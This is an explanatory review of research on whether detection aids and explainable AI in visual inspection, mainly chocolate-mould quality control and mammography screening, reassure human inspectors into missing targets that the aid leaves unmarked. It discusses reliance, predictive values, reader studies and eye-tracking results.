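# Does an AI system that can explain its decisions make people less vigilant when it reports nothing?

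## What would it mean to be reassured by a system that reports nothing?

Visual inspection means looking through images or objects for something that should not be there, such as a tumour in an X-ray, a knife in a suitcase or a flaw in a product. Hospitals, airports and factories can pair the inspector with an image classifier, an AI system that sorts pictures into categories, and leave the final decision to the person. A verdict-only system reports only whether it found a target. An explaining system gives the same verdict and, when it reports a target, also shows the basis for it, usually by colouring or boxing part of the image. These methods are called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, and are meant to let people check quickly whether the AI has made the right decision for the right reasons.

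An inspector in a chocolate factory is checking a photograph of a mould that holds 81 bars in three rows. One bar may have a small fracture. When the AI judges a mould "faulty", it also draws a red box around the suspect bar, but this time it reports "okay" and there is no box. The inspector may look less closely because the system has shown its reasons on other moulds. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments based on this task. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could set in advance when and how it would err.

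### Five outcomes, two displays

Müller and colleagues distinguish five things that can happen on a trial.

| Outcome | The mould | Verdict-only system | Explaining system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Has a fault | "Faulty" | "Faulty", box on the fault |
| Misplaced highlight | Has a fault | "Faulty" | "Faulty", box on an intact bar |
| False alarm | Is intact | "Faulty" | "Faulty", box on an intact bar |
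| AI miss | Has a fault | "Okay" | "Okay", no box |
| Correct rejection | Is intact | "Okay" | "Okay", no box |

A false alarm or an AI miss is an error by the classifier. When a highlight is misplaced, the classifier has correctly identified the mould as faulty, but the explanation method, typically a separate algorithm that runs on top of the classifier, points to the wrong place. With a verdict-only system, the same trial looks like any other correct detection.

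The bottom two rows are absent-signal trials, in which the system marks nothing, whether or not there is a fault. In both rows, the explaining system and the verdict-only system display the same thing. An AI miss also looks the same as a correct rejection until the inspector finds the fault. So if people behave differently with the two systems on these trials, the difference must come from what they know about the system or what they have got used to on other trials.

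This holds only for explanations that consist of marking a target. A chatbot can give reasons for a "no" as easily as for a "yes", and software could in principle highlight the parts of an image that support a negative verdict. Müller and colleagues say only that an XAI method will "probably" highlight nothing when the classifier misses a target.

Much of the relevant evidence comes from an older literature on visual cueing. An indirect cue indicates whether a target is present, while a direct cue marks its suspected location. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (Goh, 2005) compared the two in luggage screening. A system that gives only verdicts provides indirect cues throughout. A system that explains its decisions adds a direct cue when it reports a target, but gives only the indirect cue when it reports nothing. Müller and colleagues tell readers who doubt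 that XAI changes anything fundamental to treat their work as simply another cueing study.

### Acting on an alarm, relaxing without one

"Miss" and "false alarm" describe the machine's mistakes. Müller and colleagues call a person's failure to report a target that is present an omission error, and a person's report of a target that is absent a commission error. Other authors build a cause into these terms. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) use a definition from the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, in which people commit an omission error because the automated tool did not prompt them. Müller's definition, which doesn't specify a cause, is more useful here because inspectors working alone also overlook fractures, and the experiments have to establish whether they overlook more when the AI reports nothing.

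Research on warnings supplies one more distinction. In 2004 Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on an alarm when there is one. Reliance is refraining from action, or from precautions, as long as there is none. He had first suggested the split three years earlier, in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after an experiment in which students only partly adjusted their responses to how valid the warnings were. Alberdi and colleagues connect the two pairs of terms: undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. An inspector who eases off because there is no box is relying, in this narrow sense. (In writing on XAI, "overreliance" often covers both responses.)

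In principle, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the probability that a target is present given an alarm, and reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the probability that no target is present given no alarm. An inspector whose system raises many false alarms but never misses a fault would then have good reason to doubt the alarms, but could still trust the system when it reports nothing.

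False alarms may make people less willing to rely on a system's silence, even when that silence is trustworthy. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), students used a joystick to hold a drifting target steady while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Some of them also had a spoken alert for gauge failures. For one group, the alert went off falsely on 32 of 80 trials but never missed a failure, so silence was completely trustworthy. The experimenters had told participants which kind of error to expect. Yet on trials with no failure and no alert, this group steered worse than a group with a perfect alert, which suggests that they were still checking the gauge. The difference was statistically clear, but its size is uncertain because each group had only about eight people.

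In 2012 Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found something similar in a task closer to inspection. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine numbers, sometimes with the help of a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". The measure came from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell targets from non-targets from how much evidence they want before they report one. The second quantity is the threshold *c*:

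*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *c* means that the person needs more convincing. Reliance was then *c* after a green cue minus *c* with no aid at all, so that a positive value meant the green cue had made people more reluctant to report a target.

Two of the groups had green cues that were right 90% of the time, but one group's red cue was right 75% of the time and the other's 95%. The group with the more accurate red cue relied on the green cue, while the other group showed no reliance on it. People seem to judge a system's silence partly by the quality of its alarms. Explanations that accompany alarms might have a similar effect, since a box around a real fault may make the alarm look better founded. But Wiczorek and colleagues varied the accuracy of the cues and didn't test explanations,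 so applying their result to explainable systems is a guess.

### Reassurance and halo

Müller and colleagues name two ways in which the ability to explain might change behaviour on absent-signal trials. A reassurance effect means treating the absence of a mark as strong evidence that nothing is wrong. The inspector would reason roughly that the system shows faults when it finds them and is showing none, so the mould is fine. A halo effect is more general. In psychology, this means letting one trait of a person or thing influence the judgement of its other traits. Here the attractive trait is the ability to explain, which would lead people to trust all of the system's decisions more, including those that come without an explanation.

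Reassurance concerns silence only, whereas a halo should also make people readier to accept the verdict "faulty". On absent-signal trials, both predict a faster "okay" on correct rejections and AI misses, and more omission errors on the misses. Alternatively, people may behave the same way with both systems because the screens are identical. Before running the experiments, Müller and colleagues thought they might find either a difference or none.

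The idea of reassurance has been traced to *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). CAD software places marks, or prompts, on suspicious areas of a scan. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that clinicians had used the absence of prompts as "a sort of reassurance" when they decided not to call a woman back for further tests. They thought a clinician might stop searching too early, or might notice something ambiguous and, seeing no prompt on it, decide that it was harmless. Only the first is a loss of vigilance in the ordinary sense, but both end in an omission error.

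Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, use "XAI halo effect" to mean nearly the opposite of the halo that Müller and colleagues describe, which raises trust. In the effect Cabitza and colleagues describe, a wrong explanation makes people wary of correct advice, so they discard it. This effect cannot occur on absent-signal trials because it requires an explanation.

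### Having an aid, and having one that explains

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether having an aid makes people less vigilant when it reports nothing. The second is whether they become even less vigilant if the aid can explain itself. The mammography study bears on the first question, because Alberdi and colleagues compared readers who had prompts with readers who had no computer output. It doesn't bear on the second, because no group received a verdict alone. The chocolate experiments do, because they compared a verdict alone with the same verdict plus boxes.

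Suppose that on AI misses people commit some number of omission errors with no aid, another number with a verdict-only system and a third with an explaining system. Then

(explaining − no aid) = (verdict-only − no aid) + (explaining − verdict-only)

A study that measures only the left-hand side cannot show how much each term on the right contributes. Suppose people using a system that can explain its decisions miss ten more faults in every hundred than people working alone. All ten might be due to a machine having told them "okay", in which case removing the boxes would not help. The terms can also have opposite signs. The verdict might add thirteen omission errors and the ability to explain might remove three, for instance because people had learned from misplaced boxes that the system was fallible. Evidence that detection aids cause omission errors is therefore, by itself, weak evidence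 that explanations cause them.

### Why searching less can be reasonable

Researchers often call reduced checking "complacency". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that it arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Alberdi and colleagues, in their 2009 paper, object to the word as a judgement on the operator. They describe "normative reliance", in which people correctly learn that there is usually no target when the tool gives no prompt, and so search less. These people will then miss some of the targets that the tool misses, but searching less may still be sensible, especially where a detailed search of everything is not feasible.

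How sensible it is depends on the negative predictive value, and that depends heavily on prevalence, the share of cases that contain a target. With prevalence *p*, a system that detects a fraction *h* of targets and raises false alarms on a fraction *f* of intact cases has

NPV = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *h*)]

Take a system with *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1. If half of all moulds are faulty, about 18% of its "okay" verdicts are wrong. If one mould in a hundred is faulty, about one in 450 is wrong. A further search is worthwhile when the chance that a fault is there, times the chance that the search finds it, times the harm from letting it through, outweighs the effort of searching. At one in 450, that is doubtful for a chocolate bar but may well be true for a cancer. In the chocolate experiments, three in ten "okay" verdicts were wrong, so inspectors had good reason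 to keep looking.

Checking can also do harm. Müller and colleagues cite findings that people often worsen the combined result by overriding a system that was right, and they argue that nobody can diagnose overreliance without first saying how much checking would be optimal. In the digit-search experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, participants would have done better to trust their cues more. Someone who simply copied the weaker cues would have had a sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from non-targets) of 1.93, but participants with those cues reached only 1.64 and 1.46 in the two aided blocks. Copying the stronger cues would have given 3.03, but participants with those cues reached 2.05 and 2.39.

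None of this gives an inspector a reason to treat an explaining system differently from a verdict-only system known to be equally accurate. The formula for negative predictive value has no term for explanations. If both systems miss the same faults, an "okay" from either is equally informative, and the right amount of searching after it is the same, other things being equal. If people still search less with the explaining system, they are searching too little with it, too much with the verdict-only system, or both.

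## Do people miss more when a detection aid marks nothing?

Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where a reader (a radiologist, a trained radiographer or a breast clinician) looks at X-ray images of a woman's breasts and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers recall, and specificity is the share of healthy women they do not recall. Nearly all the aids in these studies mark a location when they find something, and the studies usually compare them with unaided reading, not with a system that gives only a verdict.

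### Fifty readers, with and without marks

Researchers at University College London tested an early detection aid, the R2 ImageChecker, with 50 mammogram readers. Each reader judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the aid's marks and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. The aid marked most mammograms, including healthy ones, so unmarked cases were uncommon. The marks did not significantly change the readers' average sensitivity or specificity.

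Alberdi and colleagues obtained the data and analysed different kinds of case separately. Readers could choose "recall", one of two grades of "discuss", or "no recall". In about 28% of cases, a reader's decision with the aid differed from their decision without it. When readers had hesitated over a healthy woman without the aid, choosing one of the "discuss" options, they tended to move towards "no recall" with it. Alberdi and colleagues found no such shift on cancers.

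This evidence is weaker than it looks because readers say "no recall" to most healthy women. If they reread the cases they had hesitated over, their decisions would usually move towards "no recall" even without an aid. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* by counting every error in the trial.

| Cases in the UK trial | Errors with the aid | Errors without it |
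|---|---|---|
| Healthy, unmarked | 9.7% | 15.5% |
| Healthy, marked | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| Cancer, correctly marked | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| Cancer, unmarked or marked only in the wrong place | 59.4% | 57.1% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. When the aid marked nothing on a healthy woman's films, readers made about six fewer false recalls per hundred decisions than they did without it. When it marked something, they made about as many as they did without it. The same people read the same films in both conditions, so this is good evidence that the absence of marks changes readers' decisions, in this case for the better.

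On the cancers that the aid got wrong, errors rose by only two points, which could easily be chance. But that row combines cancers the aid missed with those where it highlighted the wrong place. Each set of 60 cases included only one or two cancers with no mark, too few for the trial to detect any harm from the aid marking nothing.

Alberdi and colleagues also analysed only the decisions that differed between the two readings. For cancers that the aid had marked correctly, 147 decisions were better with the aid and 113 were worse. For cancers that it had missed or marked in the wrong place, 73 were better and 89 were worse. The difference between these two groups of cancers was significant (*p* = 0.027), but the test treats every decision as independent, even though each reader and each cancer contributed many.

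Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the same trial, grouping readers by skill, which they measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus one when reading unaided. For the 44 less skilled readers, the aid raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The aid had correctly marked only four of those 15.

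There are reasons to doubt this result, which would be worrying if it held up. The researchers chose the cutoff between skilled and less skilled readers after seeing where the effect lay. They also chose the six because they did well without the aid, and people selected for one good performance usually do somewhat worse the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues reply that skill did not correlate significantly with unaided sensitivity (*p* = 0.08), but that is a weak defence with 50 readers. They found no significant loss for the six when they looked only at the cancers the aid had failed on.

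### A test set with twenty failures

Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, to study the aid's failures properly. The aid had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked eleven only in the wrong place and left nine unmarked. In Study 1, 20 readers from the original trial judged these cases with the aid's marks. The researchers only wanted to estimate how often people err when the aid errs, so they planned no comparison group.

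The readers recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% with the same aid in the trial. Either the aid had misled them or these cancers were unusually hard to detect. To find out, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same films without the aid's marks in Study 2. These readers recalled 68% of the cancers.

| Cases in the new set | Correct with the aid (Study 1) | Correct without it (Study 2) | Difference in points |
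|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% | −9 |
| Healthy, unmarked (18) | 94% | 88% | +6 |
| Healthy, marked (12) | 92% | 87% | +5 |

The gap is largest for the nine cancers the AI did not mark. For seven of them, at least 18 of the 20 aided readers chose not to recall the woman.

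Some of these cancers may have been impossible for any reader to detect. Six senior readers from Study 2 looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. Alberdi and colleagues used their judgements to class six cancers as probably "occult", meaning invisible on the films. Four of the six were unmarked. Excluding those four, aided readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and unaided readers recalled 54%. The gap is still large and statistically significant, but it is based on only five cancers.

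### How much of the gap is due to silence?

The main weakness is that readers were not randomly assigned to use the aid. The researchers thought of Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1, and say they would have preferred to randomise. They describe the two groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, yet 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided ones. The aided group also did worse, though not significantly, on cancers that the aid had marked correctly, and a lack of marks cannot explain that difference.

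One rough correction is to treat the nine-point drop on correctly marked cancers as the effect of everything other than silence, and subtract it:

25 − 9 = 16 points

The same subtraction leaves 4 points for misplaced highlights. Without the six occult cancers, the drop on unmarked cancers is 21 points, or 12 after the subtraction.

Even 12 percentage points may overstate the effect of leaving a cancer unmarked. Correct marks should have helped the aided readers, so without them this group might have been more than nine points behind. Percentage points are also a poor way to compare easy cases with hard ones. A fall from 90% to 81% nearly doubles the number of misses, while a fall from 54% to 33% raises it by less than half. The aided group's odds of recall (recalls divided by misses) were 53% lower for the correctly marked cancers and 58% lower for the visible unmarked ones. By that measure,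 the absence of a mark accounts for almost none of the aided group's deficit.

The aided readers also seem to have been stricter about recalling women in general. They recalled fewer women in every row of the table, healthy or not, marked or not. The senior readers thought two of the cancers were invisible. No aided reader recalled either of these women, but six of the 19 unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other. If the cancers really were invisible, the unaided readers must have recalled the women on some other suspicion.

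The threshold *c* from signal detection theory gives a rough measure of this shift. For unmarked cases, excluding the occult cancers, the pooled percentages give a *c* of about 0.54 unaided and 1.00 aided, so the aided readers needed considerably more evidence before recalling anyone. The ability to tell cancers from healthy cases, *d*′, differed much less (1.28 unaided and 1.11 aided). The aided readers could have been reassured by the lack of marks, or they could already have been more cautious about recalls. The original trial helps more in separating these explanations, because the same readers became stricter when the aid marked nothing but not when it marked something.

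The aid also failed unusually often in the new set. It correctly marked a third of the cancers, compared with three-quarters in the trial. A third of the unmarked cases (nine of 27) were cancers, compared with between an eighth and a fifth in the trial. The researchers didn't tell the readers about the change and tried to keep the set looking like the earlier ones. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

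The high number of failures exaggerates the fall in overall sensitivity, from 68% to 52%, because it gives the aid more chances to do harm. It doesn't by itself explain why readers recalled so few of the unmarked cancers. If anything, readers who had noticed the failures would have searched harder. Study 1 tested an aid whose accuracy had dropped without its users knowing, which could happen in a clinic. The radiologist Paola Clauser, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), warns that even experienced readers might overlook a change in performance after a software update.

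### Reader studies of current systems

Recent studies have mostly had the same people read the films with and without AI, which removes the problem of unequal groups. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system from Lunit. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

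This drop is larger than the one Alberdi and colleagues found, and the comparison is cleaner in one respect. But everyone read unaided first, so any other change between the rounds, such as growing familiarity with the films, would look like an effect of the AI. The figures for the 14 cancers also don't distinguish films with no marks from films marked only in the wrong place.

In the same experiment, specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. Readers recalled fewer of these women, although following the AI would have meant recalling more. It looks as though they had become less willing to recall in general, which may explain part of the 32-point drop on the missed cancers. Subtracting the 18-point shift on the healthy cases from that drop leaves 14 points, but this is only a rough guide because it compares medians from different films.

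The subtraction may also remove too much, because this system scores each mark from 0 to 100 and a low score may itself reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy case with three AI marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something in this case for recall without AI, and two did with AI. So a system like this doesn't sharply separate marking something from marking nothing.

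Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, ran a larger study with fewer readers. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them cancer cases. Each case was read twice and discussed if either reader had flagged it. The radiologists read the full set unaided and then, after six weeks, with the Lunit AI system. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers they had caught unaided, and caught 16 they had missed.

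In individual reads, readers switched from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive six times. Of the 168 switches to negative, 57 were on cases with cancer. Nearly all of the 168 (161) were on cases the reader had originally rated 3 on a five-point scale, so readers rarely dropped a finding they had been confident about. Again, the unaided reading always came first, but practice alone seems unlikely to push decisions so strongly in one direction.

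Whether this counts as harm depends on the baseline. The unaided radiologists in this study recalled a third of the healthy women, probably because they had noticed that the list contained many cancers. The radiologists who had originally screened the same women recalled about 2% of the healthy ones and 61% of those with cancer. So the AI made the radiologists in the study miss more cancers than they had without it, but they still caught more than the original radiologists did.

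A small study of chest X-rays comes closest to isolating the effect of an aid marking nothing. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) simulated an aid that drew boxes on lung lesions, and separated the 12 lesion cases with no box from another 12 with a box in the wrong place. Three radiologists read 180 images with the aid and then, at least two weeks later, without it. On the 12 cases with no box, the first radiologist was right on eight with the aid and seven without, the second on two with it and eight without, and the third on seven with it and five without.

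On average, the aid did a little harm, but all of it came from one radiologist. That radiologist also did much better on healthy images with no box when the aid was on (98% correct, against 65% without it), as one would expect from somebody who takes the absence of a box to mean there is no lesion. The other two reported more lesions on healthy, unmarked images when the aid was on. The researchers had told all three that the aid had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Three people are too few to show how common each response is, but an average over readers may not describe any individual reader.

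Studies of this question often include too few AI misses. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) had only four. Some of the best-known results on wrong AI advice concern suggestions shown on the screen, not cases where the AI marked nothing. For example, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that experienced radiologists chose the right diagnostic category 82% of the time when the AI suggested it, and 45.5% of the time when it suggested a wrong one.

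### Do readers actually look less?

We can't tell from recall decisions whether people searched less, so several teams have tracked readers' eye movements. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with breast cancer, with and without AI. The radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without. They looked at the region of the lesion for 5.4 seconds with AI and 4.4 seconds without, and total reading time hardly changed.

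They searched less of the image with AI but did not miss more cancers overall. Sensitivity was 87.2% with AI and 81.7% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance, and overall accuracy improved. Searching less of the image works well as long as the AI points to the right places. Gommers and colleagues give no separate result for cancers that the AI missed, where any harm from searching less would show up.

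Taib and colleagues report eye movements on such cancers. Readers made 0.47 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second unaided and 0.44 with AI, which the researchers interpret as reduced search effort that left lesions undetected. The fall is statistically significant (*p* = 0.03) but only about 6%, while sensitivity on the same cases fell by almost half. Fixations per second are also weak evidence of whether a reader looked at the tumour, and a reader could look straight at it and still dismiss it. The result is consistent with lower vigilance, but it probably doesn't account for most of the missed cancers.

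Matsumoto and colleagues found that radiologists spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image and looked at more of the lungs when the aid drew boxes. But they analysed eye movements only on images where the box was correct, so their results don't show what people do when the aid marks nothing.

### From test sets to screening

All of these experiments used a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic sees. In an editorial on the work of Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the visual search researcher Jeremy Wolfe puts the prevalence of disease in North American screening at about 0.4% and points out that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. When cancer is that rare, an accurate aid that marks nothing is nearly always right, and people may be more tempted to trust it than in a test set where a quarter or a half of the cases are cancers. The experiments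 could therefore understate how much more often people overlook a cancer when the aid has missed it, though clinics see far fewer such cancers.

A Swedish trial randomised 105,915 participants in actual breast screening to AI-supported reading or to the standard two human readers. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per thousand participants against 1.76. If readers did miss some cancers because the AI marked nothing, the cancers it helped them find outweighed those misses. The trial compared whole screening arrangements, so it can't show how readers responded when the AI missed a cancer.

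People also do not always defer to a machine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied second readers who saw a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. This result covers false alarms as well as misses, and it compares the AI's opinion with a human's rather than with no opinion. Still, it suggests that some apparent trust in machines is deference to whichever opinion came first.

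### Headlines without a warning

Research on misinformation has found a similar effect. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines and left others unlabelled. People who saw these warnings rated the unlabelled false headlines as slightly more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The effect disappeared when the researchers also labelled some true headlines as true, which made it clearer that an unlabelled headline might not have been checked. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, however, Katherine Clayton and colleagues found no change in belief in unlabelled headlines. The parallel with detection aids is imperfect, because a detection aid has processed every image, while fact-checkers may never have looked at a headline that carries no warning. The absence of a mark on an image is therefore better evidence that nothing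 is wrong than the absence of a warning on a headline.

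## Why might the absence of a mark reassure people?

Readers often recall fewer of the cancers that an aid has left unmarked. The obvious explanation is that the missing mark reassures them, but there are others. For example, an inspector who has just checked ten moulds with boxes on them, at a second each, might keep the same pace for a mould without a box, which takes longer to check, and overlook a fracture.

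There are six possible accounts. Inference from silence and halo describe what people might believe about the system. Early stopping and reinterpretation describe how either belief could lead to an omission error. Saved effort and pace carry-over don't require any belief about the system. The table shows how each would change omission errors on cases the AI misses if people used a system that explains its decisions instead of an equally accurate one that gives only verdicts.

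| Account | Claim | Omission errors on AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from silence | People think that a system able to show its reasons misses few targets, so an unmarked case is probably clear | More |
| Halo | People like the explanations and trust everything the system reports | More |
| Early stopping | People who think a target unlikely give up the search sooner | More, mainly when targets take long to find |
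| Reinterpretation | People who think a target unlikely see a suspicious sign and decide that it is harmless | More, if harmless things can look like targets |
| Saved effort | Marks make other cases easier and leave more effort for the unmarked ones | Fewer |
| Pace carry-over | Marks make other cases quick, and people keep up the pace on unmarked ones | More |

### How much the absence of a mark is worth

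The risk that an unmarked case contains a target is one minus the negative predictive value. Let *p* be the prevalence, *s* the system's sensitivity (here the chance that it marks something when a target is present) and *c* its specificity (the chance that it marks nothing when there is no target, not the threshold *c* of signal detection theory). Then

P(target given no mark) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*]

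Suppose *p* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.9. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 contain a target and 900 do not. A system with a sensitivity of 0.8 leaves 20 cases with a target and 810 without one unmarked, so the risk that an unmarked case contains a target is 20 in 830, or 2.4%. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the risk is 10 in 820, or 1.2%. Someone who raises their estimate of the sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.9 should therefore halve their estimate of the risk.

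The mammography sets used by Alberdi and colleagues show that this kind of reasoning can be sound. In the original trial, each set had one or two unmarked cancers and between 6 and 11 unmarked healthy cases. The odds of cancer in an unmarked case were therefore between 1 to 5 and 1 to 7, compared with 1 to 2 across all the cases. The absence of a mark was less informative in the new set for Study 1, which had nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy cases. There it only halved the odds of cancer, from even to 1 to 2.

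In the trial, the presence of a mark was less informative than its absence. The aid put at least one mark on more than 90% of the cancers, but also on more than three-quarters of the healthy cases. A mark somewhere on the films therefore raised the odds of cancer by about a fifth at most, while the lack of any mark cut them by more than half. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that with such an unspecific tool, the absence of prompts may often be more informative than their presence. Readers who had learned this in the trial were right, but they then applied it in Study 1, where it was less true.

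### What an ability to explain adds

All of that would also hold for a system that gives only verdicts. People would draw a different inference from a missing mark when the system can explain its decisions only if they took that ability as evidence about unmarked cases. Being able to explain alarms is evidence about those cases only if it indicates sensitivity, meaning the share of real problems that the system marks.

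Explanations show most directly whether the alarms are well founded, which is a separate question from whether unmarked cases are safe. In the example above, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the system raises 170 alarms in 1,000 cases and 80 of them are right, or 47%. Suppose an inspector checks the boxes for a while and concludes that the specificity is really 0.99. Then 80 of every 89 alarms are right, or 90%, and the inspector has good reason to take them far more seriously. But the risk in an unmarked case has only fallen from 2.4% to 2.2%, so the inspector should still search unmarked moulds about as carefully as before.

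Adding highlights from a separate algorithm does not make the classifier miss fewer targets. In an experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), some workers inspecting products saw only an AI's quality score for each image, while others saw the same score plus a heatmap, a coloured overlay explaining the score. The AI was equally accurate in both cases, so a worker who took the heatmap as a sign that the AI overlooked fewer defects would have been wrong.

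The inference could still be reasonable for at least two reasons. First, better developers may be more likely to provide explanations. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to have a sensitivity of 0.7 or 0.9, and that 70% of the better systems can explain themselves but only 30% of the worse ones can. If they learn that this system can explain itself, they should expect a sensitivity of 0.84 instead of 0.80, and the risk in an unmarked case falls from 2.4% to 1.9%. That is a modest effect from a fairly strong assumption. If developers are equally likely to add explanations to good and bad systems, there is no effect.

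The second possible reason is that explanations let people confirm correct detections. When a verdict-only system reports "faulty" and the inspector finds nothing, the inspector doesn't know which of them is wrong. If the system also draws a box around a hairline fracture, the inspector can see that the detection was correct and that the system can catch faults they would have overlooked. This is evidence of the system's sensitivity, but it is one-sided, because the inspector learns about the system's misses only by finding faults on unmarked moulds. An inspector who starts to search those moulds less will find fewer of the misses, and so may continue to overestimate the system.

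If people reason in this second way, the absence of a box should reassure them more as they see more correct boxes. It should reassure them little or not at all on the first few trials, when they know only that the system can produce boxes.

### A halo needs no estimate of sensitivity

A halo effect could have the same result without any of this reasoning. In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues distinguish normative reliance from reliance that comes through trust, which they treat as an emotional state. Trust depends on experience of a tool's reliability but also on many other things, and it may end up much stronger or weaker than that experience warrants. An appealing explanation could plausibly be one of those things, although their paper is about alerting tools in general, not explanations.

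They also describe two reasons people may rely on a tool they do not trust. Simply having computer support may lead people to put in less effort, as often happens when several people share a task (social loafing). People may also rely on the tool when the image is very hard to read and they have nothing better to go on. Both could produce omission errors, but both would also apply to a verdict-only system, so they give no reason to expect an explaining system to be worse.

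If people know exactly how many targets the system misses, a halo effect and an inference about its sensitivity should lead to different behavior. A careful reasoner would ignore the system's ability to explain its decisions when judging unmarked cases, because that ability would reveal nothing more about the system's sensitivity. A halo effect could still make people less vigilant. Most of the direct evidence for a halo effect consists of trust ratings, which may not reflect changes in how people search.

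### Better-placed circles and shorter searches

In an experiment reported in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) measured both what people believed about unmarked images and how long they searched them. People looked for a T among Ls in images of 12 letters behind visual noise that imitated breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. Most participants took part online, and 163 remained after exclusions. After some practice with feedback, each did 300 trials without it.

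One group saw no cues. The other two groups sometimes saw a red circle around one of the letters. When a T was present, there was always a circle. It surrounded the T 75% of the time for the high-predictive group and 25% of the time for the low-predictive group, and otherwise surrounded an L. When there was no T, a circle surrounded an L on half of the trials. The researchers didn't tell either group how accurate the circles were.

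When a cue failed in this experiment, the circle was on the wrong letter. An image without a circle never contained a T, so the experiment had no equivalent of an AI miss. Moher and colleagues chose this design to test whether a misplaced circle makes people quit early, and it seems to. When the circle was on the wrong letter, the high-predictive group found 42% of the Ts, compared with 62% in the low-predictive group and 63% in the group without cues. The study can't show whether people miss more targets when a mark is missing.

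It does have the equivalent of correct rejections, and there the results are interesting.

| | High-predictive circles | Low-predictive circles | No circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found overall | 78% | 67% | 63% |
| Time to find a circled T | 1.55 s | 2.41 s | 3.27 s (same task, no circle) |
| Time to report "absent", circle on an L | 3.28 s | 4.51 s | 4.45 s (no circle) |
| Time to report "absent", no circle | 3.53 s | 4.43 s | 4.38 s |
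| Believed chance of a T when there is no circle | 17.8% | 26.6% | – |

On images with neither a T nor a circle, the high-predictive group answered about 0.85 seconds sooner than the group that never had circles, though everyone saw the same images. The low-predictive group did not speed up. The high-predictive group, whose circles were better placed, also thought images without a circle were safer than the low-predictive group did. These images were perfectly safe for both groups, and both saw circles equally often. The groups differed only in where the circles were when a T was present.

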